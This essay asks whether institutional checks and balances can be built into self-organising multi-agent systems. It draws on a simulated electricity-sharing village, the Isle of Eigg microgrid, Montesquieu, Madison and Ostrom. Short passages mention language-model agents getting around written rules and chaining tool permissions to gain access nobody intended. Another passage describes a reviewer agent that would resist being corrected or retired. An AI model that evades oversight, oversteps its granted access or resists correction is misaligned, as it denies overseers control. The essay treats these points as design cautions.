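# Can the checks and balances of human institutions be transferred to autonomous technical systems?

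## Self-organising systems and the question of checks and balances

A self-organising system is one whose parts change its structure, roles or rules while it runs, without a central controller. Engineers have worked on such systems to route vehicles and network packets, coordinate swarms of robots and manage energy. The parts are usually agents, programs that choose their own actions towards a goal. For most of the field's history, agents were fairly small programs with a handful of strategies, but since about 2023 developers have often built them on large language models.

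Designers of self-organising systems give agents norms, sanctions for breaking them, reputations and votes. Such ideas, borrowed from human society, are called social concepts. In human societies, however, each of these concepts is limited by others. For example, a court can overturn a fine, voters can remove an official, and a creditor can forgive a debt. In November 2015, researchers at a seminar in Germany asked how to transfer this interplay, which they called "checks and balances", to technical systems. Their summary, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Social Concepts in Self-organising Systems* (2015), calls this the most important of six challenges.

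### A village with 96 agents

A village might own its solar panels and wind turbines. Their output depends on the weather, so the village does better if households don't all run their washing machines at the same time. Each household has a software agent on its smart meter. Residents enter the hours that suit them, and the agents agree on who uses electricity when. Economists call a shared supply like this a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep people from using it and each use leaves less for others.

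Brooks, Powers and Borg (2022), in *Promoting Social Behaviour in Reducing Peak Electricity Consumption Using Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated such a village with 96 agents, building on a model that Petruzzi proposed in 2013. Each agent requests four one-hour slots a day. In an earlier version of the model, described in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (2020), each request is for 1 kWh and each slot has room for at most 16 agents. The day's 24 slots therefore have 384 places, exactly enough for the agents' 384 requests, but households tend to prefer the same hours.

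Each day the simulation allocates slots at random, which favours no agent but gives few of them the slots they requested. Agents then post their unwanted slots anonymously on an advertising board and ask one another for swaps, until ten rounds pass without a deal. An agent's satisfaction is the share of its four requested slots that it ends up holding.

Agents follow one of two strategies. A selfish agent accepts a swap only if it gains a slot it had requested. A social agent accepts those swaps too, and also repays favours by granting the requests of agents that once granted its own, provided it gives up nothing it had requested. Brooks et al. call the running record of favours social capital.

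Villages made up only of selfish agents reached a mean satisfaction of 0.683 after one day and hardly improved after that. Purely social villages began at 0.696 and reached 0.834 after 100 days, once the agents had built up favours they could call in. The best possible allocation would have given a mean satisfaction of 0.852.

Brooks and colleagues then mixed the two kinds half and half and let agents change strategy. At the end of each day every agent observes another at random. If the other agent has the higher satisfaction, the observer copies its strategy with probability

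$$P = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta(s_2-s_1)}} - 1$$

where $s_1$ is the observer's satisfaction, $s_2$ is the other agent's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly agents react to a difference. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that observes a neighbour with one more granted request out of four copies it about 12% of the time. With $\beta = 5$ the figure is about 55%.

When every hour was equally popular, the social strategy took over the whole village in all 100 runs. When requests followed real demand, taken from a survey of 250 British households, it took over in 56 runs and the selfish strategy in the other 44. Mean satisfaction ended at 0.578 in the selfish villages and 0.716 in the social ones. The social strategy won 84 of 100 runs with 24 agents, but only one with 192. In a village that mixed the demand patterns of pensioners and younger people, raising the speed of imitation, $\beta$, from 0.5 to 5 cut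 the social strategy's wins from 100 to 25.

One rule helps explain the 44 selfish victories. An agent that turns selfish keeps the favours it earned while it was social. It can still claim them from social agents but no longer has to repay any, and the others cannot cancel its credit. Brooks and colleagues identify this as an advantage for the selfish strategy, but none of their experiments removes the rule, so it is unclear how many of the victories it accounts for.

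### Norms, sanctions and powers

So far, the village runs on favours alone. Suppose the residents now write some rules. An institution is a set of rules, roles and procedures that governs how members of a group act towards one another. Its simplest part is a norm, a rule about what members must, may or must not do, which they are able to break. "Run the dryer only in your own slot" is a norm if an agent can still run the dryer at another time. Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 15131)*, define normative systems as systems in which norms play a role in behaviour and which cannot be properly described without normative concepts. For example, an account of the village that listed only kilowatts and switching times would omit that some of the switching broke the rules.

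A sanction is a penalty imposed on a member for breaking a norm. An agent that draws power out of turn, for example, might lose its first choice of slot the next day. Whoever imposes the penalty needs institutional power, which is the standing, given by rules, to change who may or must do what. Suppose the residents elect an operator who may declare a shortage, after which every agent must give up one slot. A declaration from the operator's program gives 96 agents a new duty, while the same message from a neighbour's agent changes nobody's duties.

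Instead of using sanctions, the residents could build the meters so that a dryer will not start outside its slot. Building a system so that a forbidden action is impossible is called regimentation.

A real grid of about this size, run by people rather than software agents, uses most of these devices at once. The Isle of Eigg, off the west coast of Scotland, has about 100 residents and no cable to the mainland. Each house may draw at most 5 kW. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Current Microgrid Configuration*, a slow fuse in each building enforces the limit, which is regimentation in hardware. A household that exceeds the limit loses its supply and has to call the maintenance team, which may charge £20 as a sanction. Ashden's *Isle of Eigg Heritage Trust / Islanders doing it for themselves*, written for a British energy award in 2010, records that call-outs were so rare that the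 charge had never been needed. On "red light days", when the diesel generators are running, word goes round by email and telephone, and residents put off whatever electricity use they can, although no fuse enforces this.

Isle of Eigg's *Eigg Electric* adds that residents supported the cap unanimously from the start, that the community owns the company, and that the repair team consists of trained residents. So the person who restores a resident's supply is a neighbour, who can listen to an excuse and waive the £20. Nobody had to design that leniency, whereas an agent on a smart meter would have it only if a programmer had thought to include it. Eigg is a small and unusually close community, so its record is weak evidence about larger grids whose users are strangers.

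### Why different owners change the problem

If one company writes and runs all 96 agents, it hardly needs norms, because it can give every agent a goal that serves the grid and correct any that misbehave. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's summary, social concepts become necessary when different companies and people develop, deploy and control the agents, since each agent's goal then need not contribute to the goal of the whole. For example, one household's agent may come from a firm that promises its customers the cheapest hours, regardless of the effect on their neighbours. The seminar's organisers listed several remedies that researchers had already discussed: norms that define acceptable behaviour, trust records that encourage agents to return favours, and "computational justice", or procedures inside the system for settling disputes.

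These ideas predate 2015. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) already described the need for social-science concepts such as norms in multi-agent systems as well established. According to a volume from the British AI society AISB (2019), the field has "had to borrow concepts from human societies" because the agents to which we delegate tasks must deal with other people's agents. But the field lacked a method for choosing what to borrow. *FuturICT* (2012), a plan for computing systems that would run on principles taken from working societies, acknowledges that no simple, general rule exists for finding the right interactions and institutional settings.

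### The seminar of November 2015

Seminar 15482, "Social Concepts in Self-organising Systems", ran from 22 to 27 November 2015 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre that hosts week-long research meetings. Jan-Philipp Steghöfer of Chalmers University of Technology coordinated it, and his fellow organisers were Ada Diaconescu, Stephen Marsh, Jeremy Pitt and Wolfgang Reif. They had hoped for equal numbers of computer scientists and scholars from other fields, but the 22 participants came overwhelmingly from computing, with a few exceptions such as the legal theorist Pompeu Casanovas. The seminar's question about human institutions therefore came mostly from people who build software.

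The participants split into three working groups. The "understanding" group asked what "social" means in a technical system. It settled on three conditions: an organisation exists, the welfare of the individuals and of the organisation matters, and the relations between them matter. The "engineering" group asked how a designer picks a social concept for a given problem, measures whether it works and combines it with others. It proposed a set of metrics and a pattern language, a catalogue whose entries all cover when to use a concept, how to implement it and what follows from using it.

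The "dynamics" group raised the question of checks and balances. Its members began with how the social and technical parts of a system affect each other over time, and they identified six challenges. They considered the most important to be transferring to technical systems the interaction between social concepts that provides checks and balances in societies. They also discussed conflict resolution, the distribution of power, and who bears responsibility for the influence of technical systems on society. *Social Concepts in Self-organising Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 15482)* (Diaconescu, Marsh and colleagues, 2016), published the year after the seminar, contains the full proceedings.

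The ranking is the judgement of part of a small meeting and was not backed by an experiment. Still, it draws attention to how mechanisms interact, which the engineering group's catalogue could easily miss. A designer can choose a good sanction and a good reputation system, test each separately, and learn nothing about how they behave together.

### The position paper of 2017

The best-known idea to come out of the seminar was that a system should be able to model social matters, such as obligations and relationships, while it runs, and to act on what it has modelled. *Socially-Sensitive Systems Design* (Bellman, Botev and colleagues, 2017) proposes this in a framework arranged under social values, social relations and social organisation. The same eight people had written up the "understanding" group's work, as Lewis, Bellman and colleagues (2016), in *Socially-Sensitive Systems Design*,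 so the 2017 paper descends from that group and not from the one that had put checks and balances first.

Bellman and colleagues expected their approach to bring more robust systems, more empathy with humans and fewer of the pathologies of online communities. Their central notion is "social potential", the idea that a group that has organised itself well can cope with trouble it did not foresee, as a football team with good positions and loyalties copes with an attack. They even suggested that trust between components might help determine when a space station should switch to a spare.

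They were more cautious about turning values into numbers. A borrowed sanction can damage the norm it was meant to support, as in their example of a nursery that fined parents for collecting their children late. The parents then came even later, because a price had replaced the feeling of obligation, and dropping the fine did not bring the obligation back.

The paper contains almost nothing about what should limit a sanction or the party imposing it. It does not use the phrase "checks and balances", and it covers Elinor Ostrom's design principles for self-governing institutions, which do include such limits, in one clause. Bellman and colleagues expected their systems to redesign their own organisation as they ran, and required only that this redesign also be "socially-sensitive". In the village, that would mean software rewriting the rules for who gets power at six in the evening, and the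 paper does not specify anyone who could stop it.

The organisers came closer to the question of checks and balances in *The Next Generation of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017), their introduction in Technology and Society to the set of articles that included the paper. They warned of systems with "no space for the principled violation of policy (e.g., forgiveness)" and highlighted an article by Diaconescu and Pitt on how technology can disguise who holds power. Pitt has continued to work on the subject. His paper with Scott and colleagues, *Software Engineering and Society Engineering for Self-organising Multi-agent Systems* (2025), appeared in a volume in honour of Reif, his fellow organiser ten years earlier.

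By 2025 and 2026 the question had a wider audience, because developers were running groups of language-model agents and giving them roles, reviewers and votes modelled on human organisations. These agents can follow a rule written in ordinary English, but they can also find ways around it that no programmer anticipated. A designer can now copy an institution by writing a page of instructions, with little idea of what will keep the agents within bounds.

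### Two meanings of "checks and balances"

The phrase "checks and balances" usually refers to branches of government that limit one another under a constitution. A legislature makes the law, a court can strike it down, and neither can dismiss the other at will. The Dagstuhl group instead used the phrase for social concepts that limit one another, as forgiveness limits punishment.

The simulated village contains a small working example of the Dagstuhl kind. In their earlier experiments, Brooks and colleagues tried social agents that accepted every harmless swap, no matter who asked. In mixed villages, these agents did not outperform selfish ones, but agents that kept track of favours did. Reciprocity limited generosity and so allowed it to survive. The model lacks a similar limit for agents that turn selfish. They keep the favours they are owed, and no concept such as forfeiture restricts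 how they can use them.

Constitutional checks and balances would require separate parties in the village. One program might write the rules for allocating slots, a second might cut off agents that break them, and a third, under a different owner, might review complaints and order the second to restore the supply.

The two kinds often go together in human life. A pardon, for example, is both forgiveness and a power that one official holds over a court's sentence. Software can easily have one without the other. A programmer can limit punishment in the village, in the Dagstuhl sense, by adding a line that clears an agent's record after ten days of good behaviour. But that line is in the same program as the punishment, and whoever maintains the program can delete it.

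## What makes one power a check on another

In the simulated village, a different owner is not enough to make a complaints reviewer a check on the program that punishes agents, though such a reviewer looks like a better limit than a line of code inside that program. The reviewer's orders may never reach the switches, for example, or it may have no record of why a household lost its supply.

Two eighteenth-century writers worked out most of what a check requires, with governments in mind. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu observed that people with power tend to use it as far as it will go, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". He distinguished the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes. In his view there is no liberty where one body both makes and executes the laws, or where the judge does either.

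Opponents of the proposed United States constitution took this as a demand for complete separation and complained that the draft mixed the three departments. James Madison replied in a newspaper essay, *The Federalist 47* (1788), that Montesquieu's own model, England, mixed them too. The English king could reject any law and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament tried impeachments. Madison then reviewed the American state constitutions and found none that kept the departments fully apart, even among those that explicitly required it.

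Madison read Montesquieu as objecting only to one department holding the whole power of another, and as accepting a "partial agency" in another department's acts. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison went further and argued that such mixing was necessary, because departments with no control over one another cannot keep one another within their limits. So separation of powers, which gives the making, carrying out and judging of rules to different bodies, does not create checks on its own. Three village programs with no part in one another's work would be separate but unchecked.

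### Four conditions

Neither writer gives a list, but together their texts support a definition. Party B checks party A over a certain kind of action if:

- B can stop the action, reverse it or penalise it (means);
- B can see enough of the action to judge it (sight);
- B has a reason to intervene (motive);
- B does not hold its place at A's pleasure (tenure).

One power can check another with narrow means. Montesquieu distinguished "resolving", which is ordaining something or amending what others have ordained, from "rejecting", which is annulling what others have resolved. He gave the king only the power to reject laws, and gave the nobles only the power to reject tax bills, because they had the most to gain from corruption on taxes. In the village, the reviewer can be a check without writing the rules or running the switches, as long as its orders to restore a household's supply take effect.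 If the operator's program doesn't have to carry out those orders, the reviewer can only receive complaints.

Montesquieu held that a legislature should not be able to halt the executive, whose work consists mostly of momentary acts, but must be able to examine how its laws have been executed. He contrasted this with Crete and Sparta, where certain high officials gave no account of what they did. Madison added that some powers are easier to watch than others. A legislature's powers are broad and hard to delimit, so it can hide an encroachment in complicated and indirect measures, while an executive's encroachments tend to be obvious. His evidence came from Pennsylvania, where a council of censors reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, as the constitution required, which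 made it harder for the public to watch what the legislature was doing. The village operator could similarly keep information from its reviewer by sending only a code for each cut-off, without meter readings. The reviewer could still reverse any cut-off, but would have no way to tell whether it was fair or a mistake.

Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), paired "constitutional means" with "personal motives", since a power doesn't restrain anyone if its holder doesn't care to use it. (Hamilton also claimed this essay, but the editors of the ratification documents attribute it to Madison on internal evidence.) If the village pays the reviewer's firm the same fee for each complaint whatever the outcome, and a proper investigation costs the firm money, the firm will make the most money by upholding every cut-off without reading the complaint.

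The case for tenure comes from Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, whom Madison quotes. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, but it left the judges and the executive dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. When the legislature began deciding cases that belonged to the courts, nobody could resist. Likewise, if the operator can replace the reviewer with another program after an unwelcome ruling, the operator may well do so the first time the reviewer reverses a decision.

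The definition applies to one kind of action at a time. A reviewer may be a check on cut-offs but have no power over prices, so the claim that B checks A is incomplete unless it names the action. Three of the conditions (sight, motive and tenure) come in degrees, so a check can be weak without being absent.

A written limit does not meet the definition, because it involves no party B. Madison called such limits "parchment barriers" and thought most American states had relied on them too much. An instruction telling a language-model agent to stay within its role is the same sort of barrier. It may well influence the agent, but nothing further happens if the agent ignores it.

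### Balance

A system can contain several real checks and still let one party dominate. American lawyers usually treat checks and dominance as separate matters. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, which criticizes that tradition, describes the conventional analysis as relying on one mechanism to separate the three powers and another to preserve a balance among the branches.

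A balance is an arrangement of checks in which no party can escape or absorb the others. A party escapes if it can do something important that nobody checks, and it absorbs the others if it can take over or disable whoever checks it. Virginia's legislature could absorb the other branches with its ordinary powers. As Jefferson pointed out in the passage Madison quotes, it could put any decision into the form of a law, which then bound the courts and the executive that might have objected. In the village, a program that writes the allocation rules could absorb the reviewer by adding a rule that no complaint is admissible.

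Montesquieu gives the example of the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans appointed to write down the laws. The Romans appointed no other magistrates while they worked, so the decemvirs themselves held the powers that might have restrained them. They had the consuls' power to assemble the senate and the tribunes' power to convene the people, and they called neither body together.

Dividing power among several bodies is not enough to make them effective checks on one another. In Venice, one council made laws, another executed them and a third judged. Montesquieu allowed that these councils tempered one another somewhat, but he called them "almost one and the same power" because all three drew their members from the same nobility.

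Powers can balance each other without being equally strong. Madison thought that the legislature would always be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with different modes of election and to fortify the executive. He thought even an absolute veto might not be enough, because a president might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Montesquieu wanted the legislature to grant money and command of the army for only a year at a time, because an executive with permanent funds no longer depends on anyone.

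Checks cause delay. Montesquieu conceded that three powers able to block one another would naturally come to a standstill, but he expected events to force them to move "in concert". A legislature can often wait a month, but the village has to allocate tomorrow's electricity tonight. Its designer therefore has to decide what happens when the programs block one another. If yesterday's allocation stays in force, any party that did well under it has a reason to block a new one.

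### Ambition, party and the motives of programs

Of the four conditions, motive is the hardest to build. To supply it, Madison argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". An office gives its holder influence, status and income. The holder stands to lose some of these when another department encroaches on the office, and so resists. This works even if the holder doesn't care about the constitution, provided that the other department cannot buy the holder off through appointments or pay. Madison saw the same device throughout private life, wherever people arrange jobs so that each is a check on another.

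The best-known objection comes from "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (Harvard Law Review, 2006), in which the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that members of Congress depend much more on their party than on the strength of Congress as an institution. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its members in Congress gain little from resisting the president. Congress then keeps its means, sight and tenure but loses its motive to check the president. The checking that Madison expected from rivalry between branches therefore happens mostly when rival parties control them.

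The historical record gives some support to the claim that Congress checks a president only when his opponents control it. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, the Iran-Contra hearings and the impeachments of Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton. In each case, the president's opponents controlled Congress. The two impeachments of Donald Trump, in 2019 and 2021, fit the pattern only in part, because his opponents controlled the House but not the Senate when the House voted. These examples are all famous confrontations, and they leave out the quieter occasions when a president dropped a plan because members of his own party objected.

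The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that parties now check each other, but treats this as a breakdown of Madison's design, under which members of Congress should defend their institution whoever is president. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that both camps overlook fights within parties, which have helped protect the system from the worst effects of partisan warfare. But such fights can also weaken a check. According to a post on the law blog Balkinization, *party divisions and separation of powers* (2020), disagreements among Democrats delayed the House's first impeachment inquiry against Trump by many months and narrowed the charges. Both claims can be true, because a split in the president's own party gives some of its members a reason to resist him, while a split in the opposing party makes it harder for that party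 to use its powers.

For a designer, the most useful part of Elinson's argument is that rules and procedures produce partisanship, which is not a fixed trait of the people in office. They do so by making it easier or harder for members to join forces or go their own way. If that is right, holding an office doesn't by itself give someone a motive to defend it, because the motive depends on who can reward or punish the holder.

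Madison could take ambition for granted because people already have it. The designer of a software agent has to supply a substitute, most obviously an objective. Suppose the village reviewer earns 10 points for each wrongful cut-off it reverses and loses 1 point for each investigation. The reviewer then gains points on average by investigating only if more than one cut-off in ten is wrongful, so it will soon stop investigating a fairly well-behaved operator. A higher reward for reversals would fix that, but it would also strengthen the incentive to label correct cut-offs as wrongful.

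Whoever can edit a reviewing program's objective can remove its motive. Virginia's legislature could cut a judge's pay but not change what the judge cared about. A program's motive therefore depends on its tenure in a way that a person's does not, and the designer has to ask who has the right to change the objective as well as who can switch the program off.

A second possibility is to rely on the people behind the program. If the households choose the firm that supplies the reviewer and can switch to a competitor, the firm loses money when it lets wrongful cut-offs stand. This is probably the closest software equivalent of Madison's mechanism, and it uses the conflicts between owners that created the need for norms. However, the motive is the firm's, and the program only carries it out. The objection about parties also applies if one company supplies both the operator and the reviewer, because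 the two offices then share a loyalty, much like the three councils of Venetian nobles.

A designer could also copy Madison literally and build a reviewer whose objective rewards keeping its own powers. That objective would reward resisting the operator's encroachments, but also resisting the residents when they tried to correct or retire the reviewer. This makes it a bad design unless something else can reliably remove the reviewer.

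### Redundancy, accountability and separation of duties

Engineers already use several arrangements that resemble checks. One is redundancy, in which more than one component does the same job so that the system keeps working when one fails. A backup disk protects a village's records from loss, but it does not test whether they are accurate.

Accountability means that someone can establish who did what and demand an explanation. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that laid out design principles for computer security, defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. A log that ties every cut-off to a principal lets a reviewer see who was responsible, but it becomes part of a check only if someone reads it and can act on what it contains.

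Separation of duties, the rule that no person or program may complete a sensitive operation alone, comes closest to a check in the constitutional sense, and computing adopted it long ago. Saltzer and Schroeder called their version "separation of privilege" and credited the observation behind it to R. Needham in 1973. In a passage that appears in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), they explain that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way, with one key for the bank and one for the customer.

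In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made the rule central to their account of commercial computer security, where the main worry is fraud and error in the records rather than leaked secrets. They also applied it to software, so the person who certifies that a program handles the accounts correctly is not allowed to run it.

Computing kept one part of the constitutional tradition, Montesquieu's power of rejecting. The second key-holder can block an action by refusing. This is a strong means of checking power because it works before any damage occurs and the machine enforces it. The early literature also left room for judgement. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a human an opportunity to consider whether the access is necessary.

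The two-key principle does not give the second key-holder a reason to refuse, and it does not protect a key-holder who does. It provides no appeal or reversal once both keys have turned. It covers only operations listed as sensitive beforehand, and colluding key-holders can defeat it. These gaps were probably tolerable in 1975, because the key-holders were often employees of organisations that already had auditors, contracts and courts around them. A designer who applies the two-key rule to a pair of programs does not get those auditors, contracts and courts along with it.

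### Flight computers and second signatures

Some aircraft carry three computers that each calculate the same command for the control surfaces. A voting device compares the results and passes on the command that at least two computers produce. The device can stop a command, no computer can disconnect it, and it needs no motive because it is wired to do this. However, it only compares the commands with one another, not with what the aircraft needs. It therefore works as a check on a fault in a single computer. If all three run the same program and the program contains a mistake, they will produce the same wrong command and the device will pass it on.

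The important factor in this example is independence, the degree to which a checker's errors and interests are unrelated to those of the party it checks. Flight computers have no interests, so only their errors matter, and copies of the same program have the same errors.

A bank's two-signature rule lets the second signatory stop a payment, but whether she acts as a check also depends on her interests and on what she is shown, neither of which the rule covers. If her manager signs first and also decides on her promotion, she has a reason not to refuse. If he gives her only the signature page, she can't judge the payment. If nobody will ever blame her for a bad payment, she has little reason to read the invoice. A bank can fix these problems by attaching the invoices, making both signatories answerable and having the auditor report to someone other than the manager. If the signatories are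 two software agents, one administrator may also control both accounts and be able to supply both signatures alone.

### A court that can rule but cannot enforce

Suppose the village reviewer works like a court. It can declare that the operator had no right to cut off a house, but the operator controls the switch. Whether the court has the means to check the operator depends on the difference between institutional power, which comes from rules, and operational ability, which is what an agent can actually bring about. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise.

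Their model has two layers. The operational layer is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places. An action is possible when the places that feed it hold enough tokens, and performing it uses up tokens or moves them. An agent $a$ can perform an action $t$ in the current state $M$, written $can_M(a,t)$, if the net assigns $t$ to that agent and the necessary tokens are present. The institutional layer is a list $I$ of the powers and duties in force, together with rules that add or delete entries whenever an action occurs. In the simple case where each power covers one action, the state is legitimate if, for every agent and action,

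$$can_M(a,t) \Rightarrow pow(a,t) \in I$$

Whatever an agent is able to do, it must also have the power to do. An agent that can do something without the corresponding power has an "illegitimate ability".

Marino and colleagues illustrate this with an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, the rules delete the broker's power to sell. But the goods are still in the shop and the token representing the mandate is still in place, so a broker who has received the owner's instruction can sell them anyway. The rules only edit the list $I$, while ability depends only on the tokens and on which actions the net assigns to whom, so the same abilities are reachable under every possible set of rules. To remove the ability, the designer has to change the net, for instance by making bankruptcy use up the token that a sale requires.

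Rules can also list a power that its holder cannot exercise. After the broker has sold the goods, the list still contains a power to sell them, which Marino and colleagues call "ungrounded" because the broker can no longer use it. The village would have an ungrounded power if its rules authorised the reviewer to reconnect houses but nobody gave the reviewer access to the switches. An extra rule that deletes the ungrounded power is enough to fix this kind of mismatch.

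The court's ruling can therefore remove the operator's power to keep the house disconnected, and impose a duty to reconnect it, without moving the switch. A declaration of shortage is different, because it has an effect only if the 96 other agents treat it as binding. If those agents check the court's rulings before they obey, an annulled declaration does nothing, and the court needs no force. So the same court can check the operator's declarations but cannot check its switching unless an engineer or another program acts on the judgment.

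It would also be easy to remove the mismatch between the list and the net by granting the operator the power it lacked, but the house would still be dark. Marino and colleagues do not accept such a repair without independent justification, because it may accommodate a design defect instead of correcting it.

The model is small. It assumes a single agreed record of powers and duties, and its designers repaired the example by hand, leaving automatic repair for later. The paper cites the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face platform as a reason for the work, but does not model it. The incident illustrates how agents with permission to use tools for a task can chain actions together and gain access that the designers never intended.

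### An evaluator appointed by the party it evaluates

Suppose the company that makes the operator's program also chooses and pays the firm that tests it on the residents' behalf. This looks like a failure of tenure. Madison wanted each department to have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, but he made an exception for judges. He reasoned that judges need unusual qualifications, which the method of choice should aim to find, and that because they hold office permanently, they soon lose any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

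By that reasoning, the power to dismiss matters more than the power to appoint. An evaluator on a one-year contract that hopes for renewal depends on the company to keep its position, however honest its staff are. An evaluator is much closer to Madison's judge if the company cannot end its five-year term or recover its fees, which are paid in advance. The company may still choose a lenient firm at the start, and secure tenure would then protect that leniency. The residents could reduce this risk by choosing the firm from a shortlist or drawing it by lot.

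The other conditions still apply. If the company selects which logs the evaluator receives, it can hide the cut-offs that matter most. If the evaluator may report only to the company, it has no means of its own to penalise the company or block an update. A right to publish lets the evaluator penalise the company by driving away customers. If the village's meters install no update without the evaluator's approval, the evaluator can stop a bad one.

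## What happens to a norm when it becomes code

An evaluator's contract can include a fixed term and a right to publish, and most people will understand what that means. If the evaluator is a program, a programmer has to write those protections as code and decide exactly what counts as a dismissal or a report. Anything the programmer leaves out has no effect on the system.

### From practice to program

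*The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (Jones, Artikis and Pitt, 2012) describes a method for making this translation in steps, known as sociologically inspired computing. The method starts from something people already do, such as sharing a village's electricity, and moves to an informal theory in ordinary language, then a version in formal logic, and finally a running program.

First, a researcher turns the practice into a theory by watching what people do and writing down what seems to matter. On the Isle of Eigg, she would probably record the fuse and the £20 charge but could easily miss the repair team's leniency, because no written rule mentions it.

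The second step turns the theory into logic, and Jones and colleagues divide it into two phases. In the first, an analyst works out the structure of a concept such as power or trust in a language rich enough to express it, whether or not a computer could process the result. In the second, the analyst rewrites the concept in a language suited to software, which usually means simplifying it. The analyst also has to add some details. For example, a philosopher's account of power can leave out time, but a program must specify when a power begins and ends.

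The third step, which Jones and colleagues call "principled operationalisation", is to build the program. Programmers may implement only part of the logic, as long as they know which parts they left out and why.

Jones and colleagues accept that most systems will need some simplification. They object to designers who go straight from an informal description to convenient code, because nobody can then tell what the simplification removed. One of their examples is a model of "normative power" that Oren, Luck and Miles published in 2010. It lists who holds a power, for example that any professor can oblige a student to write a conference paper. But the logic doesn't define what it means to be able to exercise that power, so readers have to rely on the accompanying English explanation.

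Another example is role-based access control, a common way for organisations to decide who may open which files. The model behind the American standard first describes a role as a way of assigning permissions, then adds that roles also involve tasks, responsibilities and qualifications, without explaining these much further. A programmer who implements only the first description will create roles that grant permissions but impose no duties.

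### Trust as a number

Software often represents trust as a number. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues argue in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* that this loses important properties of the concept. Suppose an agent in the village has done its neighbour ten favours, the neighbour has repaid four, and the program records a trust score of 0.4. Most people would forgive a neighbour that had no slots to spare and resent one that kept them for itself, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show what the neighbour can be trusted to do, since an agent that rarely repays favours may still report its meter readings accurately. And the neighbour would have difficulty disputing its score, because the program recorded no reasons.

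The name "trust" makes these losses harder to notice. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about naming programs after what they hoped the programs would do. His example, which appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post about fallacies in AI, is a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what he needed to prove, and may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes a more general version of this test, in which programmers put meaningless symbols in key places and ask whether they still admire the system.

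If we rename the village's trust score G0034, we are left with a number that rises when a neighbour repays a favour and falls when the neighbour doesn't. That may be all an agent needs to choose a swap partner, but it is much less clear that the number should be used to decide who loses their electricity. Any program called "judge", "jury" or "appeal" is worth renaming in the same way to see what it does.

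### Ostrom's principles in logic

Jeremy Pitt and two colleagues applied the method to a much larger theory, Elinor Ostrom's account of how communities share common-pool resources such as forests and irrigation water. According to a well-known argument, the "tragedy of the commons", self-interested users will exhaust such a resource even though this harms them all. Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided this by making and enforcing their own rules. Other communities had failed. She identified eight design principles that help such institutions last.

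*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses six of Ostrom's eight principles in the event calculus, a logic for stating which facts hold at which times and how actions change them. The institution it models has ordinary members and three kinds of official: a head, a gatekeeper and a monitor.

| Ostrom's principle | Counterpart in the 2012 model |
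|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The gatekeeper admits and expels members |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The head allocates by queue when the resource is plentiful and by ration when it is scarce |
| 3. Users take part in choosing and changing the rules | Members vote on the allocation method |
| 4. Monitors who are users or are accountable to them | A member checks a sample of the others and reports to the head |
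| 5. Graduated sanctions | Suspensions of increasing length, then expulsion |
| 6. Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | A suspended member can appeal to the head |
| 7. No challenge from outside authorities | No rule, because the model has no outside authority |
| 8. Smaller institutions nested inside larger ones | No rule; left for later work |

One of the rules for Principle 2 determines who may ask for resources. In plain words, an agent has the power to make a demand if it is a member, has not yet made a demand in the current round, and is not under sanction. In the event calculus this becomes:

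$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pow}(A, \text{demand}(A,R,I)) &= \text{true} \;\; \text{holdsAt}\; T \;\leftarrow \\
\text{role\_of}(A, \text{member}, I) &= \text{true} \;\; \text{holdsAt}\; T \;\wedge \\
\text{demanded}(A, I) &= 0 \;\; \text{holdsAt}\; T \;\wedge \\
\text{sanction\_level}(A, I) &= 0 \;\; \text{holdsAt}\; T
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $R$ the amount it asks for, $I$ the institution and $T$ the time. The arrow means "if" and $\wedge$ means "and". If an agent fails any of the three conditions, its demand has no effect, and the head cannot allocate it anything. But it may still be able to take resources from the pool, and taking more than its allocation is the offence the monitor reports.

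The logic is precise and, unlike most village rules, complete. It has only three conditions, so an agent under sanction cannot make a demand however badly it needs the resource. A human official applying the same rule would probably make an exception in an emergency.

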